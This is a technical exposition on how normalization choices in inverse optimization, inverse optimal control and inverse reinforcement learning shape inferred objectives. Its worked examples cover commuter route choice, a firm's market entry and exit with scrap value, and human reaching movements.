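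This method depends on the zero point instead. Adding a $4 parking charge to every route would not change the commuter's choices, but it would change the two percentages to 3.1 and 3.0 and switch the answer to $8. In Chan and colleagues' two-variable example, the three ordinary norms imply that the agent wants less of the first good and more of the second, while the relative gap implies that it wants more of both.

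### What still gets through

When the data are clean, fixing the size does not help choose among the consistent objectives. For data set 1, the weights that sum to 1 run from (2/17, 15/17) to (3/13, 10/13). They all have zero loss and cover the whole range from $8 to $18 an hour. A linear programming solver that looks for corner solutions will return one of the two ends, where B ties with C or with A.

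Noisy data also usually lead to ties, because the inferred cost is a facet's normal, which makes the whole facet optimal. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2020), in *Inverse Learning*, describe this as the usual result in inverse linear programming and warn that re-solving the forward problem with the inferred cost may not give the decision closest to the data.

The 2026 experiments by Ahmadi and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their simulated agents had 10 variables, each between −10 and 10. The facet normals were consistent with the true decision in at least 95% of cases. But when the researchers solved the forward problem again with these normals, the predicted decisions missed the true ones by a median of 66 to 81, summed over the variables. Before re-solving, the fitted point missed by 1.5 with 10 observations and 0.06 with 10,000.

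Fixing the size of the objective sometimes leaves only one candidate, which can look like success. Ahmadi and colleagues consider the region x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and an agent who chooses the corner (0, 0). The consistent cost vectors are the non-negative combinations of (1, 0) and (1, −1), which form a 45-degree wedge. Requiring unit Euclidean length leaves infinitely many of them. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1 leaves only (1, 0), because every other direction in the wedge has a negative second entry.

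An analyst who trusted the answer (1, 0) would report that the agent does not care about x₂. But an agent with the cost (2, −1), who wants more x₂, would also choose (0, 0). For that agent (0, 0) is the only best decision, whereas under (1, 0) it ties with every point (0, x₂) where x₂ is negative.

The same thing happens at any corner in two or more dimensions. If a non-negative cost lay inside the consistent cone, many nearby costs would also qualify. The only cost that qualifies must therefore lie on the cone's edge, where the observed decision is tied with another. So a unique answer from sum-to-one weights is a reason to question the assumption that the weights are non-negative.

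Weights that sum to 1 can also fit any record without being trivial. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) allows for agents who make mistakes by looking for weights whose best decision is at least as good as the agent's in every component. The loss is zero when at least one of the best decisions meets this condition. Kitaoka proves that equal weights always achieve zero loss for a certain class of feasible sets. Suppose an agent divides up to ten whole hours among several projects. Any unused hours could be added to the agent's plan, and under equal weights every plan that uses all ten hours is among the best. Equal weights therefore fit every possible record, although they do rank a ten-hour plan above an eight-hour one.

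### Trivial rewards of any size

Fixing the size of the objective excludes every trivial objective only if zero is the sole trivial objective. This is true when the feasible region is *full-dimensional*, meaning it is not confined to a flat slice of the space, as Chan and colleagues assume. Elmachtoub and colleagues make the same assumption and add that, for a flat region, the attacker can recover only the part of the prediction that lies along the region.

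In IRL the flow equations always make the region flat, and an analyst can scale any non-zero trivial reward to any size. For example, dividing the two-state reward (1, 10, 0, −9) by 20 gives it size 1 and leaves every policy optimal. A norm constraint removes only zero from the two-dimensional space of trivial rewards in that example. For an expert who sometimes takes each action, the best-fitting reward of size 1 is always trivial.

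Pauwels and colleagues get round this in continuous time by normalizing a different quantity. For a running cost l, a value function v and dynamics f, with no fixed end time, they form the residual

l + ∇v·f,

which has to be non-negative everywhere and close to zero along the observed paths. It measures how much the agent loses by making a given move in a given position. They require the average of this residual over a box of positions and controls to equal 1. The trivial cost −2xu has the value function x², so for a point that moves with velocity u the residual is −2xu + 2xu = 0, and no rescaling can bring its average to 1. The constraint excludes zero and the whole family of trivial costs with it. According to Pauwels and colleagues, earlier methods normalized only the cost itself.

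The residual corresponds to the penalties in the formula for feasible rewards. In the two-state example, the analyst would require the four penalties to sum to 1. The expert who wants to be in state 2 but picks the wrong action 10% of the time has an occupancy measure of 0.171 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0.019 for staying in state 1, 0.729 for staying in state 2 and 0.081 for moving back to state 1. The loss is the sum of each penalty times the frequency of its action, so the best fit puts all of the penalty on the rarest action, staying in state 1. The inferred reward is no longer trivial, but it leaves the expert indifferent between staying in state 2 and leaving it.

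Two other kinds of ambiguity remain. Adding a trivial cost to l and adjusting v to match leaves the residual unchanged, so the normalization does not distinguish between such versions. If the record consists of separate samples, there is also a polynomial cost that is zero at every sampled point and positive almost everywhere else. It fits perfectly and passes the normalization, but mostly encodes the list of observations. Pauwels and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the absolute size of the polynomial's coefficients, which favours costs with few terms.

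Rouot and Lasserre choose a simpler normalization. Their costs are made up of two sums of squares, each described by a matrix, and they require the diagonal entries of the two matrices to sum to 1. These entries are never negative, so the constraint is the counterpart of requiring non-negative weights to sum to 1, and it keeps the problem convex. In four test problems they recovered the true cost exactly, without a penalty on the coefficients. This success depends on the family of costs, because the normalization itself excludes only the zero cost. For a vehicle that moves in the plane at unit speed, their family still contains the trivial cost (‖u‖² − 1)², which satisfies the constraint when multiplied by 1/3.

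## What does fixing one coefficient do?

An analyst can fix a single number in the objective instead of its overall size. In inverse optimization and inverse optimal control, analysts usually set one of the weights to 1. Economists who study decisions over time usually set the reward of one action to zero in every state. Each choice excludes objectives that a limit on overall size allows, and assumes something about the agent that can't be checked against the recorded decisions.

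### One weight set to 1

If we fix the commuter's weight on a dollar, m, at 1, the weight on a minute, t, is the value of a minute in dollars. Fixing m rules out the zero vector. For data set 1, where the commuter takes route B every day, the wedge of consistent weights shrinks to the interval of t values from 2/15 to 3/10. The ties at the two ends remain. The weights with m = 1 form a line, which is convex, so a solver has one problem to solve instead of one for each pattern of signs.

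Setting m to 1 also means assuming that the commuter dislikes spending money. This rules out the perverse fit to data set 2 (route A on one day, C on another), whose weights (t, m) are proportional to (−1, −5). An analyst who mistakenly set m to −1 would recover that fit, with t = −1/5.

Fixing a weight also makes the answer independent of units. With weights that sum to 1, the value of time inferred from data set 2 was $8 an hour with time in minutes and $18 an hour with time in hours. With m = 1 it is $8 in either unit, but with t = 1 it is $18 in either unit, so the answer now depends on the arbitrary choice of which weight to fix.

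Both figures come from the same suboptimality loss, which averages 2.5t + 0.5m a day on data set 2 as long as B is the cheapest route.

| Value of time per hour | Loss with m = 1 | Loss with t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $0.83 | 6.25 minutes |
| $12 | $1.00 | 5.00 minutes |
| $18 | $1.25 | 4.17 minutes |

With m = 1, the loss is 2.5t + 0.5 while B is the cheapest route. It falls as t falls, until t reaches 2/15 and B ties with C. Below that, C is the cheapest and the loss is 2.5 − 12.5t, which rises as t falls. With t = 1, the loss is 2.5 + 0.5m while B is the cheapest. It falls as m falls, until m reaches 10/3 and B ties with A. Below that, A is the cheapest and the loss is 12.5 − 2.5m, which rises as m falls.

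The two entries in each row measure the same mistakes, one in dollars and the other in minutes. At $8 an hour, 6.25 minutes are worth $0.83, and at $18 an hour, 4.17 minutes are worth $1.25. Each candidate objective converts between minutes and dollars at its own rate. If the analyst counts errors in dollars, an objective can make the commuter's wasted minutes count for less by putting a low value on time. If the analyst counts them in minutes, an objective can make wasted dollars count for less by putting a high value on time. Data set 3 gives $8 and $18 for the same reason.

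An analyst can easily solve the problem both ways. When the data are free of errors, both versions allow the same range of values, so a wide gap between the two best fits is a sign that the estimate depends heavily on errors in the data and the units used to measure them.

### When the fixed term does not matter to the agent

Suppose an employer refunds the commuter's fares, so the true weight on money is zero, and the commuter takes route A every day because it is the fastest. With m = 1, route A is optimal for every t of at least 0.3, so the analyst learns that time is worth at least $18 an hour. No finite t describes this commuter, and a solver that picks the smallest weights that fit would return exactly $18 an hour, where A and B tie. With t = 1, route A is optimal for every m from 0 to 10/3, which includes the true value, m = 0.

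A weight that is small but not zero causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose the time weight is 1 and the data are consistent with any money weight between 0.01 and 0.09. If the analyst rescales so that the money weight is 1, the value of a minute is anywhere from about $11 to $100.

In inverse optimal control, an analyst often doesn't know which of several candidate terms matter. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, measure how far an observed path is from satisfying the conditions for optimality. The unknowns are the weights and a *costate*, which gives the marginal value of each state variable over time. Solving for the costate's path leaves a quadratic function of the weights and the costate's starting value, which is minimized when all of these are zero. To avoid this solution, they use prior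 knowledge of the problem, typically by assuming that one weight equals 1.

In simulations of a linear system with quadratic costs, with perfect observations and a correct list of terms, the method's error in the weights was about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.07 to 0.70 for three methods that repeatedly solve the forward problem. It took 4 seconds, while the others took 68 to 280. But the true weights were random positive numbers, so the experiment never included a term that the agent ignored. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear which observations would make the method fail.

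If the analyst fixes the weight of an irrelevant term, the data may not determine the other weights. Suppose a person reaches for a cup, and the candidate terms are effort and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), with weights w₁ and w₂. The violations of the optimality conditions are linear in the weights, so we can write them as w₁a + w₂b, where a lists the violations under effort alone and b those under jerk alone. If the person minimizes only effort, a is zero. When the analyst sets w₂ to 1, the violations equal b whatever w₁ is, so every effort weight fits equally badly.

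Measurement noise moves the vector a slightly away from zero, and the solver then returns w₁ = −(a·b)/(a·a). With b = (1, 1), the effort weight w₁ is −100 when a = (0.01, 0) and +100 when a = (−0.01, 0). If the analyst sets w₁ to 1 instead, the jerk weight is −0.005 or +0.005, both close to the correct value of 0.

*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) allows the list of candidates to contain irrelevant terms. Its method builds a *recovery matrix* from any segment of a path, with a column for each candidate term and each entry of the costate. The rank of this matrix shows whether the segment contains enough information to determine the weights up to scale, and lengthening the segment can raise the rank but never lower it. The analyst can choose the scale afterwards, when it is clear which terms matter. Jin and colleagues also point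 out that a system resting at an equilibrium satisfies the optimality conditions but provides no information about the objective. An analyst who had set one weight to 1 could still get an estimate from such data.

*On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet, proposes a related check for noisy human movements. It applies a singular value decomposition to the optimality conditions and compares the results with a known true objective in simulations at several noise levels. The smallest singular value is the smallest violation of these conditions that any weight vector of length 1 can achieve. If the next smallest is almost as low, a very different set of weights fits nearly as well, and noise determines which set the method selects. In the reaching example, the best vector of length 1 is about (1, −0.005), so the analyst finds the effort term without having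 to guess that it matters. However, the answer again depends on the units of the terms, as it does whenever an analyst fixes the overall size of the weights.

Such checks are needed because a poor fit is easy to miss in this field. According to *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one earlier study's predictions of simple reaching movements were off by 7 degrees on average, and by more than 15 degrees for some joint angles. Many other studies do not compare their predictions quantitatively with the measured movements. Results are also sensitive to the choice of terms.

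### An action with a known reward

Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models for agents who repeatedly choose among a few actions, such as firms that decide each year whether to stay in a market. These models assume that each action also carries a random payoff that only the agent sees, so the agent takes every action with positive probability, given by a formula called softmax. The analyst fixes the spread of the random payoffs in advance, which sets the scale of the rewards. The rewards are then still ambiguous up to potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged here too.

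To remove it, the analyst picks one action in each state, the *anchor action*, and declares its reward, usually zero. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this is enough to determine every other reward, following work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The key is a property of the softmax formula. If Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of the state, then

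Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of the action and values are in units of the random payoffs' scale.

Suppose a firm leaves a market in 25% of the years it is in and enters in 5% of the years it is out. The discount factor is 0.9, and payoffs are measured in units of $100,000. The analyst assumes that leaving and staying out both pay nothing.

1. A firm that stays out gets 0 this year and is still out next year, so this action is worth 0.9V(out). By the formula, it is also worth V(out) + log 0.95 = V(out) − 0.051. Therefore V(out) = 0.51.
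2. A firm that leaves gets 0 this year and is out next year, so leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.46. It is also worth V(in) + log 0.25 = V(in) − 1.39. Therefore V(in) = 1.85.
3. The other rewards are V(s) + log π(a|s) minus 0.9 times the value of the next state. For staying in, this is 1.85 − 0.29 − 1.66 = −0.10. For entering, it is 0.51 − 3.00 − 1.66 = −4.15.

The analyst concludes that staying in the market loses $10,000 a year and that entering costs $415,000.

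This firm has four rewards, but its behaviour consists of only two independent probabilities, so behaviour alone can't determine the rewards. Potential shaping leaves one free number per state, and the known reward of the anchor action in each state fixes it. The known reward doesn't have to be zero. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor action is replacement, and Kang notes that the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification.

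Setting the reward for an anchor action to zero in every state excludes all trivial rewards except the zero reward, which a norm constraint excludes. In the two-state example with "stay" and "go", if the reward for staying is zero in both states, a trivial reward needs v(s) = 0.9v(s) in each state, so v must be zero. This excludes (1, 10, 0, −9), which satisfies any norm constraint after rescaling. In the econometric model, the data can rule out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would take each action equally often, and this firm does not.

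### The building the firm could sell

Suppose the firm owns its building and sells it for $400,000 when it leaves, an amount known as its *scrap value*. The assumption that leaving pays nothing is then wrong. The table gives, in thousands of dollars, the firm's true payoffs and three other sets that produce the same behaviour.

| Action | True payoffs | Leaving and staying out pay 0 | Payoffs average 0 in each state | Logs of the probabilities |
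|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 30 | −10 | 86 | −29 |
| Leave | 400 | 0 | −86 | −139 |
| Enter | −775 | −415 | −116 | −300 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 116 | −5 |

The last two columns use rules that Rawat and Rust describe. One comes from a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues. It replaces the anchor action with a policy whose expected reward is known to be zero in every state (here, a coin toss between the two actions). The other uses the logarithm of each probability as the reward, which fits any record perfectly.

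The building's sale value explains the numbers in the second column. A firm that stays another year postpones a $400,000 sale, which costs it $40,000 at a discount factor of 0.9, so its true profit of $30,000 appears as a loss of $10,000. An entrant pays $775,000 but gets a building whose sale next year would be worth $360,000 today, so the cost of entry appears as $415,000. In general, with a scrap value S and a discount factor γ, the estimated profit is too low by (1 − γ)S and the estimated entry cost is too low by γS.

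Kang calls the anchor action "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions even though the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Both are right. Nothing the firm does in its present market could contradict the assumption that leaving pays nothing, so the analyst will not discover the error until something changes.

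### Which predictions survive

Economists estimate such models to predict the effects of untried policies. Here are three changes to the firm's market, with the yearly probabilities of leaving and entering under the true payoffs and the analyst's estimates.

| Change | Leaves, true | Leaves, predicted | Enters, true | Enters, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| A $100,000 grant to each entrant | 28% | 28% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
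| A 50% tax on yearly profit | 33% | 22% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| A 10% yearly risk of a flood that destroys a firm that stays | 47% | 30% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

The prediction for the grant is exactly right. The grant adds $100,000 to the reward for entering in both sets of payoffs, so the two sets still differ only by potential shaping and lead to the same behaviour.

The analyst predicts the wrong sign for the tax's effect. The firm really earns $30,000 a year and would lose half of it. The analyst thinks the firm loses $10,000 a year, so a 50% tax that refunds losses would seem to give half of that back. The analyst would also get the effect of any other policy that multiplies a payoff wrong. A 20% refund of entry costs would be worth $155,000 to an entrant, but the analyst would calculate $83,000.

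The flood changes the probabilities of moving between states, and potential shaping preserves behaviour only under the probabilities used to compute it. The analyst's payoffs give the building no resale value, so they omit the loss of that value when a flood destroys it. This overstates the reward for staying by 0.9 × 0.1 × $400,000 = $36,000 a year. Changes in the discount factor, such as from higher interest rates, also cause errors.

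The analyst's predictions stay correct under some changes in the probabilities. Suppose demand alternates between good and bad years, and the building sells for $400,000 in both. If a policy makes good years more common, the predictions are still correct, because the error in the payoffs is the same in good years as in bad ones. If the building instead sells for $500,000 in good years and $300,000 in bad ones, the predictions under the same policy will be wrong.

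In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (2014), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed that the usual data cannot separate a firm's fixed costs, entry costs and scrap value. In their numerical example, some estimated effects also have the wrong sign. Kalouptsidi and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that Rawat and Rust quote, similarly call for caution because predicted behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumption, although important classes of predictions are robust to it.

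An analyst who has outside information, such as resale prices for similar buildings, should use it to set the reward for leaving. With those prices, the analyst could set the reward to $400,000, and the same three steps would recover the true payoffs. Without them, the analyst can repeat the prediction with several plausible scrap values. The predicted effect of the grant would be the same each time, but the predicted effect of the flood would vary with the assumed value.

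### Rewards that depend only on the state

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced, tries to avoid anchor actions by restricting the form of the reward. Its classifier, which learns to tell the expert from a learner as in the methods that Kostrikov and colleagues studied, gives each transition from s to s′ a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h to absorb any potential shaping. Kang shows that if training ends with a learner that the classifier cannot tell from the expert, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. An economist could calculate the same quantity directly from the recorded behavior. The score can be separated into a reward and a potential only because g does not depend on the action.

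The two-state example shows why this works. A trivial reward v(s) − 0.9v(s′) depends only on the state if it is the same for staying and going, which requires v to be equal in both states. Only constant rewards remain. In general, Kang's version of the result has four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action leads to a single certain next state.
- The expert's options connect all the states closely enough.
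- Training reaches its ideal end point.

Under these conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant.

Fixing one coefficient does not exclude every trivial reward if the agent's options do not connect the states. For example, if a shop moves from summer to winter and back whatever its owner does, any reward that depends only on the season, such as 5 in summer and 0 in winter, is trivial. Random transitions can have the same effect. Suppose that from every state an agent can either move to Y for certain or toss a coin between X and Z. Rewards of 0 in X, 1 in Y and 2 in Z make the two actions equally good, so the agent's behaviour could not distinguish these rewards from a constant one.

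The restriction to state-only rewards can also be false. In the firm example, such rewards would have to treat staying in and entering alike, because both lead to being in the market next year. The model would then predict that a firm outside the market enters as often as a firm inside it stays, but the actual rates are 5% for entering and 75% for staying. Data can therefore refute the state-only restriction, unlike the choice of an anchor action. The restriction suits tasks in which only the situation matters, such as reaching a location, but not decisions with entry costs and sale prices.

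When the restriction is appropriate, the reward can carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. An imitation method that did not separate the reward from the potential failed completely, while an ant trained on the adversarial method's reward learned to crawl. Researchers sometimes drop the restriction. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) apply the method to poker with rewards that depend on states and actions, which gives up the guarantee. They do this because the restricted version requires observing the next state, which they consider infeasible in many settings.

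Others add an anchor action to the adversarial method. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues did this in 2026 for readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. They set both the payoff of leaving and the potential of the state the reader then enters to zero, so the reward for reading can depend on the action. They then used the estimated rewards to predict the effects of different pricing policies. Kang cautions that the classifier gives the exact probabilities needed for this step only when the next state is certain for each action.

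The zero payoff for leaving has the same role here as the firm's scrap value. Predictions about a different order of episodes are still correct if leaving is worth the same to a reader after every episode, but not if its value varies during the story.

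## What does starting from a reference objective do?

An analyst often has a guess at the whole objective before seeing any decisions, such as an estimate from an earlier study. In the classical operations research formulation, the analyst keeps as much of this guess as the decisions allow. Ahuja and Orlin define the inverse problem as changing a given cost vector c⁰, the *reference*, by as little as possible so that the observed decision x̂ becomes optimal:

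minimize ‖c − c⁰‖ subject to c·x̂ ≤ c·x for every x in X.

These formulations measure the change from the reference objective by the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) or by the largest one (the maximum norm), and each entry can have its own weight. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) still uses the L1 form. The reference selects one objective from a consistent set that may contain many, but the formulation doesn't exclude the zero objective.

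### A linear program and its dual

Suppose the constraints are Gx ≥ h, so that every consistent cost has the form Gᵀy with non-negative multipliers y. If we write the new cost as c⁰ + a − b, where a lists the increases and b the decreases, the L1 problem becomes

minimize Σⱼ (aⱼ + bⱼ) subject to Gᵀy = c⁰ + a − b and y, a, b ≥ 0,

with yᵢ = 0 for every constraint that x̂ satisfies strictly. For the maximum norm, the analyst adds a variable θ, requires aⱼ + bⱼ ≤ θ for every j, and minimizes θ. Both are ordinary linear programs, as Ahuja and Orlin proved. Unlike a constraint that fixes the size of the cost, this formulation doesn't require the analyst to split the problem into pieces.

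The dual problem shows how far the reference has to move. If the reference is inconsistent with the decision, its distance from the consistent set is

the maximum over x in X of c⁰·(x̂ − x) / ‖x̂ − x‖*.

The numerator is how much lower the reference objective is at x than at x̂, the agent's choice. The denominator is the dual norm of the difference between the two decisions. This is the largest absolute change in any component when distance from the reference objective is measured in the L1 norm, and the sum of the absolute changes when it is measured in the maximum norm.

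In data set 1, the commuter takes route B every day. Suppose the reference objective values time at $30 an hour, with weights (0.5, 1). Route B then costs 18 and route A costs 16, so the commuter could have saved 2 by taking A. The two routes differ by 10 minutes and $3. The L1 distance from the reference to the consistent set is therefore 2/10 = 0.2, and the nearest consistent weights are (0.3, 1). With the maximum norm, the distance is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the nearest weights are about (0.35, 1.15). Both pairs of weights imply a value of time of $18 an hour, the edge of the consistent set.

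A reference below $8 an hour moves up to $8 in the same way, and a reference between $8 and $18 does not move. Analysts who start from $9 and $17 will each find that their guess fits the data. A reference that moves always ends on the boundary of the consistent set, where the observed decision ties with an alternative.

### When the nearest objective is zero

Now suppose the analyst gets a sign wrong and starts from (1, −1), which describes a commuter who dislikes delay but enjoys spending money. Every non-zero vector in the consistent set has a positive money weight at least 10/3 times its time weight. Moving from zero toward any of these vectors at first brings the time weight closer to 1, but it moves the money weight away from −1 more than three times as fast. The nearest consistent weights are therefore (0, 0), so the analyst gets the trivial objective again.

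The dual gives the general condition. The ratio in the dual can never exceed the size of the reference, ‖c⁰‖, which is also the reference's distance from zero. Zero is therefore a nearest consistent objective exactly when some feasible alternative reaches that limit. What such an alternative looks like depends on the norm:

- **Euclidean length:** it lies straight down the slope of the reference cost from x̂. Equivalently, the reference is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to every consistent cost.
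- **L1 norm:** it changes every entry by the same amount, each in the direction that the reference favours. Entries with a reference weight of zero can change by less, in either direction.
- **Maximum norm:** it changes only the entry with the largest reference weight, or only those entries if several tie.

For the commuter, an alternative can be a mixture of routes. Taking A on 52% of days, B on 20% and C on 28% takes 29 minutes and costs $4 on average, which is one minute less and $1 more than B. The reference (1, −1) favours exactly this direction, so zero is the nearest objective under all three norms.

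The condition depends on units. With time in hours, the same reference is (60, −1), and under the L1 norm the condition now requires a mixture that saves an hour for every extra dollar. No mixture saves a minute for less than 30 cents, so the condition fails, and the nearest consistent weights become (60, 3.33), or $18 an hour. Measuring each change relative to the size of its reference weight removes the dependence on units, but for this reference the answer is then zero.

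Sabol and Yoshida (2026), in *Tropical Fermat–Weber Problems over Non-Finite Data and their Inverse Formulations*, study where to place a facility so that the weighted sum of its distances to a set of sites is smallest. Their inverse problem is to find the weights closest to a reference that make a given location optimal. Zero weights always do this, but they consider the risk harmless. They argue that, whichever norm measures the distance to the reference, zero weights are chosen only when no other weights make the location optimal.

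This is nearly right in their setting, where the reference weights are positive and the new weights cannot be negative. Moving slightly from zero towards any nonzero consistent weights then reduces the L1 and Euclidean distances to the reference, so zero is never the closest choice. Under the maximum norm, zero can tie with other weights. In one of Sabol and Yoshida's examples, a certain location is optimal only for weights of the form (s, 0, s). If the reference is (1, 2, 1), then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are both at a maximum-norm distance of 2, so a solver could return either.

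Inconsistent records are a more common cause of a zero objective. For data set 3, zero is the only consistent objective, so the method returns it whatever the reference. For data set 2, the weights (−1, −5), which imply that the commuter likes delay, also fit if the analyst allows negative weights. Zero is closer to the reference (0.5, 1) than any positive multiple of these weights, so the method avoids them but still returns the trivial objective.

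Chan, Lee and Terekhov minimize the misfit instead of requiring an exact fit, and their model can include a constraint that keeps the cost within a distance κ of the reference. This excludes zero if κ is smaller than the size of the reference. The table shows the weights with the smallest average suboptimality loss when this approach is applied to data set 3, starting from (0.5, 1) and using the L1 norm with time in minutes.

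| Allowed distance κ | Best weights (t, m) | Value of time per hour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1) | $30 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 1) | $18 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 1) | $12 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | (0.13, 0.97) | $8 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | (0, 0) | none | 0 |

The loss keeps falling until it reaches zero, so the fit gives no reason to stop at any particular κ. By choosing κ, the analyst in effect chooses the value of time.

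### Adjusting the constraints as well

If an observed decision x̂ lies inside the feasible region, the analyst may have the wrong region. Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, therefore apply the nearest-reference idea to the constraints. The analyst supplies a prior estimate of each row of G. The method changes these rows as little as possible to put x̂ on the boundary of the feasible region, then uses as the cost the row of the constraint that x̂ meets with equality.

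To exclude the trivial solution, the method requires the multipliers y to sum to 1. The cost is then a weighted average of the rows, so it can be zero only if the rows allow it. But the method can also set a row to zero, which can make a zero cost possible again.

In one of their examples, the prior region is x₁ ≥ −3, x₂ ≥ −3, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, and the observed decision is (2, 2). Putting (2, 2) on the boundary requires changing one of the first two rows by 1.77, the third by 1.41 or the fourth by 2.12, so the method changes the third. Its new coefficients (p, q) must satisfy 2p + 2q = 0, and the nearest such pair to the prior (1, 1) is (0, 0). The constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, which excludes nothing, and the inferred cost is zero. The geometry is the same as before, because the permitted rows form a line through the origin at right angles to the prior.

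Chan and Kaw prove that their method never returns a zero cost vector or a zero row if every right-hand side and every prior row is non-zero. They note that the condition on the right-hand sides may be strong, and suggest small changes to the inputs when it does not hold.

| Change to the inputs | Adjusted constraint | What the agent appears to want |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand side of the third constraint from 0 to 0.1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 | Less of both |
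| Prior for the third row from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) | x₁ ≥ x₂ | Less x₁, more x₂ |
| Penalty for changing the third row from 1 to 10 | x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 12 | More of both, mainly x₂ |

Each change avoids the trivial solution, but the three inferred agents have different preferences. Those preferences also depend on the details of a change. Under Chan and Kaw's formula, lowering the right-hand side to −0.1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, so the agent appears to want more of both goods instead of less. In the last row of the table, the second constraint needs exactly the same change as the first, and changing the second instead would give an agent who mainly wants x₁.

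In another example, the method returns a nonzero cost but still erases a constraint. The prior region is x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ −4 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the observed decision is again (2, 2). The decision meets the first constraint with equality, so the inferred cost is (1, 0). It violates the third, and the smallest correction sets both of that constraint's coefficients to zero, which leaves the region unbounded. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the constraint has to change to admit the decision. If the constraint is written as −x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and its right-hand side is changed to −0.1, the correction gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.

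### A prior over objectives

Bayesian methods replace the single reference with a *prior*, a probability distribution over objectives. A *likelihood* gives the probability of the observed decisions under each objective, and multiplying the two gives the *posterior*, up to a constant. The nearest-objective formulation is the special case of finding the posterior's peak when the prior density falls exponentially with distance from c⁰ and the likelihood is 1 for consistent objectives and 0 for all others.

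Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. They assumed that an expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the value of the action under the candidate reward and α represents confidence in the expert's skill. For problems where most states have negligible rewards, they suggested Gaussian or Laplace priors centred on zero. A Laplace prior has a sharp peak and falls exponentially on both sides.

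A prior centred on zero favours small objectives, because c and c/2 explain optimal choices equally well but c/2 has the higher prior density. With error-free choices and the 0-or-1 likelihood, the posterior peaks at zero. Taking logarithms turns such a prior into a penalty on size, like those analysts add to margin losses.

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood does depend on scale, because larger rewards make the expert's choices more predictable. Suppose the analyst knows that the commuter values time at $12 an hour, so only the size k of the weights (k, 5k) is left to infer, with α = 1 and a prior density proportional to exp(−6k). Routes A and C are each worse than B by 5k, so the probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + 2e^(−5k)).

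| Days on route B | Most probable k | Probability of B at that k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 88% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 99% |

After one day, the most probable commuter is indifferent between the routes. Further days on B outweigh the prior, but the estimate of k grows only logarithmically with the number of days.

Adding a trivial reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior along that direction is just the prior, however much data there is. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward is 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. With unlimited data and a Gaussian prior centred on zero with equal spread in every entry, the most probable reward is the shortest vector among those equivalent to the true reward. It is about −0.25 for staying in state 1, −0.22 for leaving it, 0.75 for staying in state 2 and −0.28 for leaving it, and the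 negative values come entirely from the prior.

### Uncertainty about the direction

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) considers only weight vectors of length 1, which rules out objectives close to zero. Its default prior is uniform over all directions, but an analyst with a reference objective can instead use a prior concentrated around it. The paper models errors either as noise in the recorded decisions or as random variation in the agent's weights from one decision to the next.

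A uniform prior is still an assumption, and its results depend on the unit of time. In data set 1, with error-free choices, the posterior is flat across the wedge of consistent weights and zero outside it. The average direction is $12.91 an hour with time in minutes and $11.09 with time in hours, which matches the incenter in both cases. With time in minutes, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from $8.24 to $17.74 an hour, and it is equally wide after one day or a thousand. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi find that the likelihood is also constant over ranges of directions in a two-variable example with linear constraints and noisy decisions, because each corner of the feasible region is optimal for a whole range of directions.

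They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true direction if the agent's options vary enough to distinguish that direction from every other. Their experiments used 20 decision variables and a new feasible region for each observation. The linear problems had 75 random constraints plus bounds on each variable, and the quadratic problems had a single curved constraint. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the average angular spread of the posterior, in degrees, for the lower noise level in each case.

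| Observations | Linear, noisy decisions | Linear, varying weights | Quadratic, noisy decisions | Quadratic, varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
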